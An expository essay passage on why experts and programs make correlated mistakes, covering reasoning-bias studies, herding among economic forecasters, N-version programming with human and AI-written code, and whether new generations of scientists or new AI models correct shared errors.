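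Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found that tests had more in common. They tested 331 people in Atlanta on Linda-type problems, two kinds of problem about base rates (how common something is in a population) and a card puzzle. In the puzzle, people see four cards, such as A, D, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They should choose the A and the 7, but many choose the 4, which cannot disprove the rule.

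A common factor behind three of the tests correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence. It mostly reflected skill with probabilities, since it explained 74% of the variation in scores on Linda-type problems but only 11% on the card puzzle.

Measurement error affects these results too, because it pulls correlations towards zero. A standard correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Applying it to Burgoyne and colleagues' figures gives:

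| Pair of tests | Measured correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linda-type problems and base rates | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Linda-type problems and card puzzle | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Base rates and card puzzle | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The two probability tests measure nearly the same thing, but the card puzzle remains largely separate. So the objection that unreliable tests understate real differences is partly right, but correcting for unreliability doesn't reveal a single ability. Most of the biases that Teovanović and colleagues tested had reliabilities above 0.70. If intelligence was measured at least that well, their true correlations with it would still be below about 0.36.

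On the other base-rate test, people had to estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to have skin cancer after a positive result, when 1% of people have the disease and the test is 99.5% accurate. The right answer is about 67%. People who did better on the other tests, including the intelligence tests, gave answers further from the truth. Measurement error can't explain this either, because random error can shrink a correlation but doesn't tend to reverse it. Stanovich and West had found the same pattern, and Burgoyne and colleagues left this base-rate test out of their common factor.

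The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement about how closely bias and intelligence are related. Probability problems resemble mathematics, while Teovanović and colleagues also included tasks such as judging a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Their participants were all undergraduates, who may have varied less in ability than the people in Atlanta, about half of whom had never attended college.

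### How often people err, and which way

Whether a group can correct its errors by averaging depends on whether people differ in how often they make a mistake (its level) or in which mistake they make (its direction). None of these correlations shows whether a group can do this. Here are the answers four samples gave to the bat-and-ball problem. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, report the two published experiments. In Woike's changed version, a golden bat and ball cost $5,000 together and the bat costs $4,000 more than the ball, so the ball costs $500 and the tempting answer is $1,000.

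| Sample | Right answer | Tempting answer | Tempting answer as share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woike, original problem | 43.5% | 53.2% | 94% |
| Woike, changed version | 36.6% | 57.8% | 91% |
| Sundh and colleagues, first experiment | 33.3% | 60.1% | 90% |
| Sundh and colleagues, second experiment | 33.6% | 62.6% | 94% |

At least nine in ten of the people who got the problem wrong gave the same wrong answer, 10 cents instead of 5. In the second experiment, the average of the 5-cent and 10-cent answers is 8.3 cents, and the median is 10. Adding ten thousand more people who reasoned in the same way would not change either figure, because almost nobody guesses too low to offset the high answers.

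Even people who solve the bat-and-ball problem seem to make the same mistake first. Frederick noticed that they had often written 10 cents, crossed it out and put 5, while nobody had done the reverse. Sundh and colleagues argue that both answers come from exact calculation, since people who say 10 cents have correctly solved the wrong equation, x + 1.00 = 1.10. They contrast this with an experiment in which people judged the area of an irregular blob by eye, and their errors formed a rough bell curve. Averaging can reduce scattered errors like these, but it can't correct the error that results when most of the group uses the same wrong equation.

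Burgoyne and colleagues' participants also tended to make the same mistakes. On the ten card puzzles, picking two of the four cards at random would give an average of 1.7 right answers, but participants averaged 0.74. On the seven Linda-type problems, tossing a coin would give an average of 3.5 right answers, and participants averaged 2.3. On the base-rate problems where a stereotype suggested the wrong answer, they were right 37% of the time. A majority vote would make these results worse, as it did for the trick questions in the discussion of Condorcet's theorem.

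These tests are better at detecting differences in level than differences in direction. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so people can't make different mistakes on it. Even a more detailed score can hide direction. To measure the framing effect, people rate the same choice twice, once described as a gain and once as a loss. The Decision-Making Competence scale uses the size of the change and ignores its sign. If one person's rating rises by a point and another's falls by a point, they get the same score, although the two changes would cancel out in an average. Berthet prefers to keep the sign, because prospect theory predicts which way the rating should move.

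In the skin-cancer problem, two people's errors could partly cancel if they went in opposite directions. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is would say 99.5%, and someone who ignores the test would say 1%. Their average is about 50%, which is closer to the right answer of 67% than either answer. Burgoyne and colleagues scored only the distance from the right answer, so their published averages don't show how often people's errors offset each other this way.

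The same weakness can also lead people to err in opposite directions. In Berthet's test of anchoring (the pull of a number that a person has just seen), participants estimated a quantity, saw a number between 20% and 180% of their estimate, and then estimated again. Two equally suggestible colleagues will err in opposite directions if one has seen a low number and the other a high one, but in the same direction if both have seen the same number in a memo.

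Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of one's own opinion, works similarly. Burgoyne and colleagues cite research in which it was unrelated to cognitive ability. A committee of brilliant people who agree could therefore be as one-sided as any other committee. If half of them held the opposite opinion, their biases would offset each other, even though every member was just as biased. In both cases, the useful variety comes from what people have seen or already believe, and it could exist even if they all reasoned in the same way.

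### Finding the better reasoners

Differences in how well people reason help a group only if it can find the better reasoners and is willing to follow them. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of avoiding some bias, independently of the others. In a group of ten, at least one member will avoid it 97% of the time, but a majority will avoid it only about 5% of the time, so a group that decides by majority vote will rarely benefit from the members who avoid the bias.

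It also matters whether the same people avoid every bias. If they do, a group can find its best reasoner once and follow that person on everything. If seven biases are unrelated, only about one person in 4,600 avoids all seven, but a group of ten has an 82% chance of including, for each bias, at least one person who avoids it. The group must then learn whom to follow on each question, which is much harder. The evidence points to something between these extremes. Skill at probability problems carries over to similar problems, but less reliably to avoiding other biases.

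Confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Frederick asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who gave the wrong answer, 10 cents, guessed 92% on average, while those who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, guessed 62%, probably because they had noticed that the obvious answer was wrong. A group that deferred to whoever found the question easiest would choose someone who got it wrong.

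These guesses could still help a group find the right answer through the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose a share p of the group answers 5 cents and everyone else answers 10. On Frederick's figures, the people who answer 5 cents predict that 62% will agree with them, and the others predict at most 8% for that answer. The average prediction for 5 cents is at most 0.62p + 0.08(1 − p), or 0.08 + 0.54p. The method therefore picks 5 cents whenever p is above 0.08/0.46, or about 17%, because the actual share is then larger than the average prediction.

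The method would therefore have found the right answer in all four samples in the table, although only a minority of people gave that answer in each. The method might have failed in another online panel that Woike analyzed, where only 11.7% were right. The calculation assumes that people in these samples would have made the same predictions as Frederick's respondents, but they might have predicted differently.

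Finding someone who can spot an error may not be enough to correct it in others. Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* describes 59 studies that Meyer and Frederick published in 2023. After the researchers told online participants that 10 cents was the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, nearly half of them still gave it. A colleague without a researcher's authority might do no better, at least without explaining why the answer is wrong.

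Groups can also choose members by their past results, but any good result is partly luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of people on a test average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. When they retake it, they average about 1.4 if the correlation between attempts is 0.81, and about 0.9 if it is 0.50. Luck may help explain why Sung Won Sohn, the economist mentioned earlier, fell so far in the rankings.

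Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that a group can identify good judges. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which entered tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Its volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. Each year the project grouped roughly the best 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2015 that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running. If their earlier success had been only luck, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

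The result shows that past accuracy can identify people who will do well later, but not how much of their success was individual skill. Superforecasters also worked with other excellent forecasters, and the researchers list this richer environment among the reasons for their accuracy. Selecting them depended on hundreds of questions that soon had clear answers. A hospital board or a cabinet makes fewer decisions and may wait years to learn whether it was right.

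Where no such record exists, an organization could select for a thinking style instead. The leading candidate is actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which it predicted how well students judged the quality of arguments, even after accounting for their cognitive ability. But the improvement in prediction may be small. In another study they cite, a combined measure of thinking styles explained only 3% more of the variation in reasoning scores after accounting for scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test.

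In the forecasting tournament, open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did intelligence and political knowledge. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) found a likely reason in estimation experiments, where open-minded people did better because they collected more information before answering. A group of such people should be more accurate, but if they all consult the same sources, their remaining errors could still be correlated.

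## How common training leads experts to the same mistakes

Experts can make the same mistake without speaking to each other, because they learned from the same textbooks or use the same data. If the standard model of an economy leaves out bank failures, everybody who relies on it will overlook the danger of a banking crisis. If a statistics office reports growth of 2% when the economy is shrinking, every economist who trusts the figure starts from the same error.

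Experts may also publish forecasts they don't believe. A forecaster who is wrong alone looks incompetent, but one who is wrong along with everyone else can say that nobody could have known. Economists call this kind of imitation reputational herding. Suppose being wrong alone harms a forecaster's reputation five times as much as being wrong with everyone else, and being right does no harm. Everyone else forecasts growth, but this forecaster thinks a recession has probability q. The expected harm is then q from forecasting growth and 5(1 − q) from forecasting a recession, so forecasting a recession is better for the forecaster's reputation only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. Ten forecasters who all privately thought a recession was 80% likely could therefore all publish forecasts of growth.

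In an information cascade, people copy others because they think the others know something. In reputational herding, people may have accurate opinions but keep them quiet. An anonymous survey could reveal those opinions, but it couldn't supply knowledge missing from the textbook they all used.

### Recessions that economists missed

Loungani (2001) compared private-sector forecasts of economic growth with actual growth in many countries from 1989 to 1998. He concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". Forecasts from international organizations such as the International Monetary Fund were very similar to the private ones. He wrote in *How Clear is the Crystal Ball?* (2001) that forecasters predict slowdowns but are "unable or unwilling to call recessions", which leaves open whether the cause is ignorance or herding.

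An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the record to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), those countries had 153 recessions, and the private-sector consensus predicted only five of them by April of the year before. An and colleagues found that forecasters generally knew a recession year would be different from other years, but badly misjudged the size of the recession until the year was almost over. Private and official forecasts were again virtually identical, so the IMF's forecasts would have added almost nothing to the private ones.

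Forecasters did better at predicting recoveries. Loungani (2002), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, explains that recessions in industrialized countries have tended to last less than a year, so forecasts of growth for the following year were usually correct. When a recession lasted longer, the forecasters were wrong. A shared habit of predicting a return to normal would produce this pattern, since forecasters would be right in most years but nearly all of them would be wrong in the same years.

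Forecasts of American inflation went wrong in a similar way. In December 2020, the median Federal Reserve policymaker forecast that prices would rise 1.8% in 2021. They rose more than 5%. A year later, the policymakers' forecasts for 2022 ranged from 2.0% to 3.2%, with a median of 2.6%, and inflation was above 5% again. Every forecast was too low, and even the highest missed by more than the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts.

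The next widely shared forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63% on average. The economy instead grew by more than 2% in 2023. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because an event with a 63% probability fails to happen 37% of the time.

### Whether anyone could have predicted them

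An unpredictable event also makes every forecaster wrong at once. If an economy grows by 3% in an average year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and no warning signs of a bad year, it shrinks in about 7% of years. The best forecast is always 3%, so a thousand flawless forecasters would all predict 3% and miss every recession.

An and colleagues found that economists also miss strong booms, and regard this as suggestive evidence that forecasters are reluctant to absorb good or bad news. But forecasters who absorbed all the available news would still miss booms that came without warning, so the finding doesn't settle whether forecasters are reluctant.

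How forecasters revise their predictions is more informative. If they used news fully, one cut to a forecast would not make another cut more likely. An and colleagues found that forecasters revise slowly in ordinary years and faster in recession years, though still too slowly to avoid large errors. But because recession years are picked out afterwards, their forecasts would fall step by step even if every forecaster had used news fully. Such cuts may reflect a reluctance to accept bad news, but they don't prove it.

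Beaudry and Willems (2018) found in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* that recessions are more likely in countries where the IMF's past growth forecasts were too optimistic. This is better evidence against pure bad luck, because some recessions probably had a warning sign that forecasters could have seen by comparing old forecasts with results.

Both causes seem to have contributed to the errors in the inflation forecasts. The policymakers could hardly have foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which raised energy and food prices. But inflation was already above 5% when they predicted that it would fall by about half.

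Adding more forecasters with the same training won't help, whether the cause of an error is that training or an unpredictable event. An outsider with other methods might correct a shared mistake, but nobody can predict an event that left no clues. Tasks where the right answer never changes are useful to look at because they rule out unpredictable events as the cause.

### Errors in measured constants

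The speed of light doesn't change from year to year, so an unpredictable event can't explain a wrong measurement of it. Physicists publish such measurements with error bars, which show how far off they think the value might be. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small.

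They tested this by counting how often a new result was more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. With accurate error bars and a far more precise new measurement, this should happen about 2% of the time, but it happened more often. Henrion and Fischhoff compare this to overconfidence in psychological experiments, where typically 20% to 45% of true values fall outside the ranges that people are 98% sure contain them. Shlyakhter (1994) used the same kind of test to measure experts' overconfidence in projections of national populations and American energy use.

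Laboratories can report error bars that are too narrow without sharing any errors, because each may underestimate its own independent noise. Averaging their results would still remove most of that noise, but it wouldn't remove an error they all share. Suppose ten laboratories each report an uncertainty of 1 unit, but all rely on a published value for the viscosity of air that adds a shared error of typically 2 units. If the results are treated as independent, the uncertainty of their average appears to be 1/√10, or 0.32. The actual uncertainty is √(4 + 0.1), or about 2, which is more than six times as large.

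After many announced results failed to hold up, particle physicists eventually agreed to take a discovery seriously only if chance alone would produce a signal that strong less than about once in 3.5 million tries. The rule makes everyone more cautious without requiring anyone to think differently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The most thorough test of whether experts working separately make independent mistakes comes from computer programming. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a related method, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if they disagreed. N-version programming could make software extremely reliable if the versions failed independently.

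In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption. They gave the specification for a simple anti-missile program to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a given circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other.

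Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out a common mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

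Distance between the programmers did not prevent this. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have had none in common.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the shared mistakes.

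Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. A programmer who forgets the 180-degree case is unlikely to test for it, and so is a colleague with the same misconception. If so, careful checking can make each program more accurate while making the remaining errors more correlated.

### Why programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that people who work in complete isolation should still be expected to fail together. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is:

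average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. They therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that on one input in a hundred, 10% of programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is one in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. They actually fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1², or once in 10,000. In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, reducing the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions instead of the five needed if failures were independent. On any input where more than half of the programmers fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as in the trick-question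 example.

How hard an input is depends on what the programmer knows, so shared training can explain why many programmers find the same inputs hard. An expert in computer arithmetic would have known about the problem with cosines. Let θ be the proportion of a population of programmers who fail on a given input. If two programmers come from populations with different training, A and B, the probability that both fail is the average over inputs of θ for A multiplied by θ for B. Suppose that 10% of each population fail on one input in a hundred and none fail on the rest, but the hard inputs are different for A and B. A program from A and a program from B will then never fail together, whereas independent failures would sometimes coincide.

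Knight and Leveson's experiment can't show how much of the overlap came from training, because all the programmers were American computing students. Every shared failure involved versions from both of the universities they attended, so a mistake by one lecturer is an unlikely explanation. The failures could still have come from gaps in what nearly every computing student learned.

### The criticisms, and what voting still achieved

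The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They said the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. They also said their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had produced different results.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers most of the criticisms convincingly. Knight and Leveson's versions failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while the versions in one of their critics' experiments failed on 27%, although that experiment may have used harder test cases. Knight and Leveson also found no evidence that their critics' latest experiment had tested for independence. A NASA experiment whose research team included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and those programs did not fail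 independently either. The use of students and small programs remains a limitation, but it applied to all the university experiments.

Knight and Leveson's own data show that N-version programming worked well, and they never claimed it was useless. The table below shows how often a majority vote among randomly chosen versions would fail, calculated from their published counts.

| Versions voting | Failures per million cases | Failures per million if independent |
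|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 3 | 37 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.002 |
| All 27 | 0 | 0 |

Voting among three versions removes about 95% of the failures, even though the remaining failures are more than 30 times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. A majority vote among all 27 would have made no mistakes, because no more than eight ever failed at once. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.6% for one version to 0.02% for three.

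Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, reanalyzed Knight and Leveson's data and concluded that using several versions of a program is significantly better than trying to write one excellent version, especially where failures are expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that experiments have found diverse software more reliable "on average" than a single version.

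Airliners need more than an average improvement, because engineers aim for no more than one critical failure in a billion hours. Testing would take more than 100,000 years of continuous operation to demonstrate that rate. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at this level of reliability.

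### The same program written by AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They requested 69 programs from the original specification, using combinations of five such systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 initial tests. The students' results provide nearly a matched human baseline, because the task, the number of tests and the definition of failure were the same in both experiments.

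Individually, the AI programs were more reliable than the students' programs. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, and the average was 387 failures per million cases, compared with 702 for the students' programs. At least two AI programs failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. The ratio for the students' programs was 10, so the AI programs may look more independent.

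That comparison is misleading because it counts a case the same whether two versions failed on it or twenty did. Ron and colleagues' figures imply that 18 of the 48 AI versions failed on the same 419 cases. Voting among three versions therefore removed only 66% of the failures, compared with 95% for the students, and left 131 per million. Voting among five would still leave about 111 per million, compared with 10 for the students.

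Most of the shared failures came from one misunderstanding in geometry. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared across languages and systems from different companies. But because the result depends heavily on one mistake in one small program, it can't show how AI and human programmers compare in general.

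*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, testing 12 mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems, but had no human group. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions had little effect on whether their programs failed together.

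## Whether new generations of scientists correct old errors

Experts who learned the same mistake in training eventually retire, and people with later training take their place. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", rather than because they are persuaded. This idea, often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time", is called Planck's principle.

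The principle assumes that scientists' convictions harden with age and that newcomers don't share them. If both assumptions are true, generational change could correct even a mistake that everyone in a field makes, but only slowly. Suppose careers last 40 years and 2.5% of a field's scientists retire each year. If nobody ever changes their mind and every newcomer accepts a new theory, the theory needs 20 years to win a majority. If each newcomer instead copies the view of a random colleague, the theory's share of supporters stays the same on average, however many people retire.

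### Age and the acceptance of new theories

In the best-known test, published in 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond studied what 78 scientists wrote about evolution between 1859, when Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, and 1869. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, age had no influence on whether these scientists accepted the theory. Other summaries describe a weak influence, and one reports that those who rejected evolution were about ten years older than those who accepted it.

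Scientists who accepted evolution and those who rejected it could differ in average age by ten years even if age had only a weak influence on acceptance. With that gap, if a quarter of the scientists rejected evolution and the ages of the whole group had a standard deviation of 15 years, age would explain only about 8% of the variation in acceptance.

Messeri's study of plate tectonics contradicts Planck more directly. Older geologists accepted the theory, which holds that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, earlier than younger ones did. The effect of age can also change during a controversy. McCann found that the first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to him. Younger French chemists converted more quickly than older ones only after 1785, when most of the field was coming to accept the theory.

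The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that most scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. He points out that Darwin's colleagues accepted the core of his theory soon after he published it, and that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years. Retirement is too slow to explain such quick changes. If careers last 40 years, retirement replaces only 30% of a field in 12 years. Even if every newcomer accepted plate tectonics, about 86% of the remaining geologists would have to change their minds for acceptance to reach 90%.

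These examples all concern theories that won, with strong evidence behind them. A false belief that a whole field still holds can't appear in such a study, because nobody knows it is false. The historical record may therefore make scientists look better at correcting themselves than they are.

### What happens after a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, acknowledge that tests of Planck's claim on scientific revolutions have given it little support. They suggest that scientists have too much to lose by ignoring a revolutionary theory once it has emerged, and that established scientists may have more influence over ordinary research, where no single discovery settles the argument. To test this, they looked at what happened to biomedical subfields after a leading scientist died.

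Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers on similar topics by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. Each set of related papers counted as a subfield. The algorithm ignored citations and co-authorship, so it could also pick up papers by people with no connection to the scientist.

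To estimate how these 3,076 subfields would have developed if the star had lived, the researchers matched each of the star's papers with papers from the same journal and year by eminent scientists who were still alive. They also matched on the scientist's age, the number of authors and the number of citations. For example, they matched a 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, with ten others, including one on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson. This gave them 31,142 comparison subfields. They then measured how much output, excluding the star's own papers, changed after a death, relative to the change in the comparison subfields over the same period.

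| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By anyone | +5% (uncertain) |
| By the star's former co-authors | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (uncertain) |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |

The growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues stress that these people were not necessarily new to science. The result supports the saying about funerals better than it supports Planck's explanation. The death of a star did make room for different work, but much of that work came from established scientists in other fields, so it didn't depend on a new generation growing up.

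The new papers dealt with the subfield's central topics but drew on different sources. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield became 14% more common, while those that cited some of its earlier work didn't increase. Such variety could expose a shared mistake. But Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the new papers radically disrupted their subfields, and they warn that the papers' results need not contradict what researchers there already believed. The study shows that fields change direction after a star's death, but not that they correct errors.

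It is also unclear what had kept the outsiders away. The main reason can't be that the stars controlled funding and journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Excluding these six from the analysis hardly changed the results.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 13% after a star with above-median citations died, but by only about 4% after a less cited star died. On this account, outsiders stayed away because of what they expected to happen, and the stars need not have been stubborn or wrong. The researchers did not measure beliefs, however, and outsiders might also have stayed away because they thought an excellent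 scientist would solve the interesting problems first.

The stars' collaborators may have had more direct control. Papers by people outside the star's circle rose by 14% where relatively few collaborators had served on NIH panels, but showed no detectable rise where more had served. This is only a correlation, and several similar comparisons in the study were not statistically significant. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, also argues that established scientists' position and influence often matter more than their age alone.

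### Aging and the uptake of new ideas

If older scientists are slower to take up new ideas, their slowness should matter more as the workforce ages. Clancy's *age and the impact of innovations* reports that the share of American PhD scientists and engineers aged 40 to 55 fell from about half in 1993 to just under 40% in 2019. Most of that drop was offset by a rise in the share over 55. Nintil's *age and science* quotes research attributing most of this aging to the large baby-boom generation. A fall in retirements explains another 8% of the aging. Retirements most likely fell because, after 1994, American universities could no longer force staff to retire.

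Younger scientists seem to take up new ideas more readily. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analyzed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were especially likely to do so, so youth isn't the only factor. Experience also helps ideas spread. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical researchers, found that people close to an innovator in the research network adopted young innovators' ideas the most, while people further away adopted more from mid-career innovators.

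Cui, Wu and Evans found in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* that the average age of the works a scientist cites rises from about eight years to twelve over a 40-year career. This rise is real but smaller than the gap between some disciplines. The average reference is 12.7 years old in mathematics and 7.1 in computer science. That gap isn't usually taken as a sign that mathematicians make more mistakes, so the rise over a career doesn't by itself show that older scientists do.

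The same researchers found that scientists become more critical as they age, and that critical citations disproportionately target younger authors. They interpret this as a defense of old ideas against new ones. But their software counted any citation that contrasts or compares two works as critical, and some of the criticism presumably identified real errors by younger scientists. Cui and colleagues also found that topics turn over less in fields with more older scientists, but say they cannot identify the cause.

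A later version of this research, published in *Science* in May 2026, covered 12.5 million scientists. The researchers called a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the older research in the field, and novel if it cites earlier work in new combinations, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service. As scientists age, their papers become less disruptive but more novel. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than the United States and Japan.

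Researchers dispute whether the disruption score measures disruption. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reanalyzes the finding about aging scientists with other citation measures and calls for researchers to rethink how they interpret the score. The score also doesn't depend on whether a paper is true. A mistaken paper would count as highly disruptive if it led everyone to stop citing earlier work, while a careful paper that corrects one number in an old theory probably wouldn't.

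Scientists also differ in how quickly they move into new fields as they publish. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Longevity of Innovation*. The number of fields a scientist has published in grows roughly in proportion to N^β, where N is the number of papers and a higher β means more movement between fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so going from 10 papers to 100 would multiply his fields by about 5. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, whose β was 0.23, the same increase in papers would multiply them by 1.7.

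In a sample of 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, those with a high β were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as those with a low β were at the start. Moving between fields may therefore do some of what Planck expected from a new generation. Alternatively, people with unusual ideas may be more likely to move.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that senior scientists adopt fewer ideas proposed by AI systems, and that scientists in general prefer proposals that resemble their own work. A senior scientist may refuse an AI system's proposal because they have seen a similar one fail, rather than because they resist new ideas.

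### What students take from their teachers

Generational change corrects a shared mistake only if students don't learn it from their teachers. Lin and colleagues compared 87,840 scientists with their main supervisors on β, a measure of research style. Students tended to resemble their supervisors, though less so if they joined late in the supervisor's career. Some of the resemblance may arise because students choose supervisors who already work the way they want to. A student can also share a teacher's style without sharing the teacher's false beliefs.

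Scientists seem to keep relying on what they read as students. According to Pittwire, the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's first paper. So people of different ages in the same department have learned from different literatures, which gives them some chance of making different mistakes.

Older colleagues reduce that difference. The *Science* paper compared preprints, which authors post before peer review, with the published versions, and also examined citation patterns within research groups. It found that older scientists push younger ones to cite older work. Lingfei Wu, one of the senior authors, admits that he recommends two-decade-old papers to his own students. He also sees this as one way a field preserves what it has learned, and scientists who didn't know the old papers would probably repeat some old mistakes.

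The evidence favors Mercier's view for well-supported theories, since most scientists in those cases changed their minds while still working. Generational change probably matters more where the evidence is weak or ambiguous, but the studies above mostly measure citations and topics, so they can't show how many errors new generations correct.

### Replacing one AI model with the next

Developers replace AI models much faster than a scientific field replaces its members. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested 105 language models released over about five years, and OpenAI's alone ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. When a developer moves all its users to a new model, any mistake the new model no longer makes disappears from every copy at once, with no older copies left to persuade. But any new mistake also appears in every copy at once, and the old model can't catch it unless somebody keeps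 it running.

A new model can also inherit mistakes, because developers train successive models on much of the same text. A growing share of web text now comes from earlier models, so a new model may learn from them much as a student learns from a teacher.

A model can be more accurate than its predecessor and still repeat its mistakes. Suppose an old model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and its successor gets 200 wrong. If the old model gave the same wrong answers to all 200, comparing the two models would reveal none of the successor's mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would be wrong on only about 60 of the same questions, and the old model would be right on the other 140 that the successor got wrong. The successor is equally accurate in both cases, but the two models are useful checks on each other only in the second.

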